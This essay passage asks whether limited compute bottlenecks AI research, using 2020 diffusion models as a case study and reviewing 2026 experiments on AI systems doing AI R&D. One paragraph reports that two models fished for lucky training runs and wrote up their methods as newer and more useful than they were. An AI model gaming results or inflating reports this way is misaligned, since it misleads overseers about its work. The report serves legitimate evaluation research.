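Barnett's figures understate the total compute that went into each invention, because they leave out failed trials, earlier work that the invention built on, and later tests at larger scale. They can also overstate how much compute was necessary, because researchers with more chips tend to run more experiments. The diffusion paper is an extreme case, since nearly all of its 800 exaFLOP went into the models for large pictures, not the one for CIFAR-10.

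The compute used for new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold per year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold per year, so researchers have also been spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take a million exaFLOP. It is unclear how much of the growth in compute comes from harder problems and how much from larger budgets. A fixed stock of chips would be a serious constraint if the growth comes mostly from harder problems, but a mild one if it comes mostly from larger budgets.

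### Diffusion beside the language-model evidence

The simple loss brought a large gain that did not depend on a large training run. In Nichol and Dhariwal's ImageNet tests, its advantage was as clear in short runs as in long ones, and a model trained mostly on the simple loss made better images than one trained on the variational bound for 7.5 times as long. That implies a compute-equivalent gain of more than 7.5, well above that of most single changes Gundlach and colleagues tested.

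Measured by likelihood, the result is the opposite, and the simple loss made training about 7.5 times less efficient. The model trained on it took 1.5 million updates to reach a score that the model trained on the bound reached in 200,000.

Gundlach and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues both measure gains by validation loss, which for language models is a form of likelihood. A study that scored image models by likelihood would have recorded the main breakthrough of 2020 as a large step backwards. Extra experiments would not have helped a researcher who used that score either, because part of the advance was judging the models by the pictures they produced.

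This case is evidence against a strict version of the bottleneck argument, in which every major advance needs experiments near the largest scale of its time. It is much weaker evidence about how often small-scale experiments are enough.

### Limits of a single case

People discuss diffusion models in this context because the method eventually worked, which makes the case a biased sample. Methods that did well in small experiments and then failed in large ones rarely become famous. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought's notes mention a study of filtering training data, which found that filtering helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would therefore have chosen the wrong method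 for large training runs.

Text diffusion is a useful check because it is a poor example of success through reformulations that need little compute. A simpler objective helped only slightly, and the method still needs more training compute than autoregressive models do.

The 2020 model's network is another complication, because it relied partly on designs that other researchers had developed after 2015, while compute was growing quickly. But the Transformer took only modest compute to train, which suggests that developing these designs didn't necessarily require enormous experiments. The growth in hardware may have helped more by supporting a large field, in which hundreds of groups tried network designs and a few proved widely useful.

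Images are also unusually easy to judge at small scale. A person can tell whether a 32 by 32 pixel image looks like a truck, and a network with 36 million parameters can generate one that does. Many language abilities have no equivalent small-scale test. Epoch AI's essay points out that training a model like GPT-2 on human feedback, or training it to reason, would plausibly have been a waste of time. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) strengthens a model's successful attempts, so it achieves little if the model almost never succeeds. Researchers can think of such methods early, but they need a fairly capable model to test them.

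Finally, cheaper hardware may have led to the idea indirectly, by drawing more researchers into the field, as dynomight argues it did for GPT-2. If this also happened with diffusion, counting only the compute used in the successful run leaves out most of hardware's contribution.

This objection is somewhat weaker in the scenario under dispute. Human researchers crowd into fields where results come easily, but a very large AI workforce could assign researchers to neglected methods before cheap hardware made them attractive. It would still have to divide its chips among those methods. There would have been enough compute to test diffusion as one of a hundred neglected methods, but perhaps not as one of a million, most of which lead nowhere. Choosing well among the methods would then matter more than the number of researchers.

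### Whether AI systems can find such changes

All of this assumes that AI systems can come up with useful reformulations. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported an experiment at Epoch AI that tested this. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for the later stage of training language models. The standard for comparison was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

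Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement, and 15% after a correction for its slower training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups also made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were.

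Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Both models had the central idea but couldn't make it work fully, so the difficulty wasn't only a lack of ideas. However, the comparison covers only one human invention, and most human researchers would also fail to match a successful paper on demand.

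*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI system writes the code. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100. At a fifth of the chip's peak speed, that is about 28 exaFLOP, enough to train the 2020 CIFAR-10 diffusion model seven times. The budget is therefore about right for finding an improvement like the simple loss.

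The human baseline was the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 experts, with at least two experts per problem. This baseline used 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach comparable scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

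If models keep getting better at choosing experiments, a fixed stock of chips will produce more research progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments, by making Claude Opus 5.0 reason for longer between them. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the longer reasoning may have had no effect.

Compute could still become the main constraint, because chips take up a larger share of the cost of each discovery as research labour gets cheaper. In the same study, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The full GPU budget costs $100, which is about 1% of the expert's cost and a third of Opus 5.5's.

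To see whether the models were inventing anything, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of their final submissions:

- "tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe
- "composed" ones combined published components in a new way
- "modified" ones changed the structure of a component
- "invented" ones included a component that did not exist in the literature

None of the 540 experiments counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 others from the most successful attempts. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed and 8% were modified. So the result doesn't show that models are worse than people at inventing methods, and 40 hours of computation on an unfamiliar problem may be too little for either to invent one.

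The 2020 diffusion model might not have counted as an invention on this scale. It combined the 2015 forward process with an existing type of network and an equal weighting of noise levels that Song and Ermon had used in 2019, so "composed" or "modified" would describe it fairly well. Models rarely submitted modified methods before GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of their more efficient attempts were already composed. An improvement as important as the 2020 one may therefore not require the kind of originality that the models did not show.

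Choosing a measure could be a greater obstacle. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring function from four problems and gave them to two models, which then had to choose their own measure of progress. The models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, although the drop was not statistically significant with only four problems. A researcher trying to improve diffusion models in 2015 would have faced a similar difficulty.

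In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, people worked with AI to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This saved considerable labour, but the task had a clear score and did not require a new method. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, so the failures from October may soon be out of date.

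A closer test would give an AI system the 2015 diffusion paper, the score-matching work of 2019 and a small compute budget, and ask it to find a way to generate better images. Current models' training data already includes the answer, so the test would need a capable model trained only on text from before June 2020. Varying the compute budget and the number of AI systems working on the problem separately would show which mattered more for this discovery.
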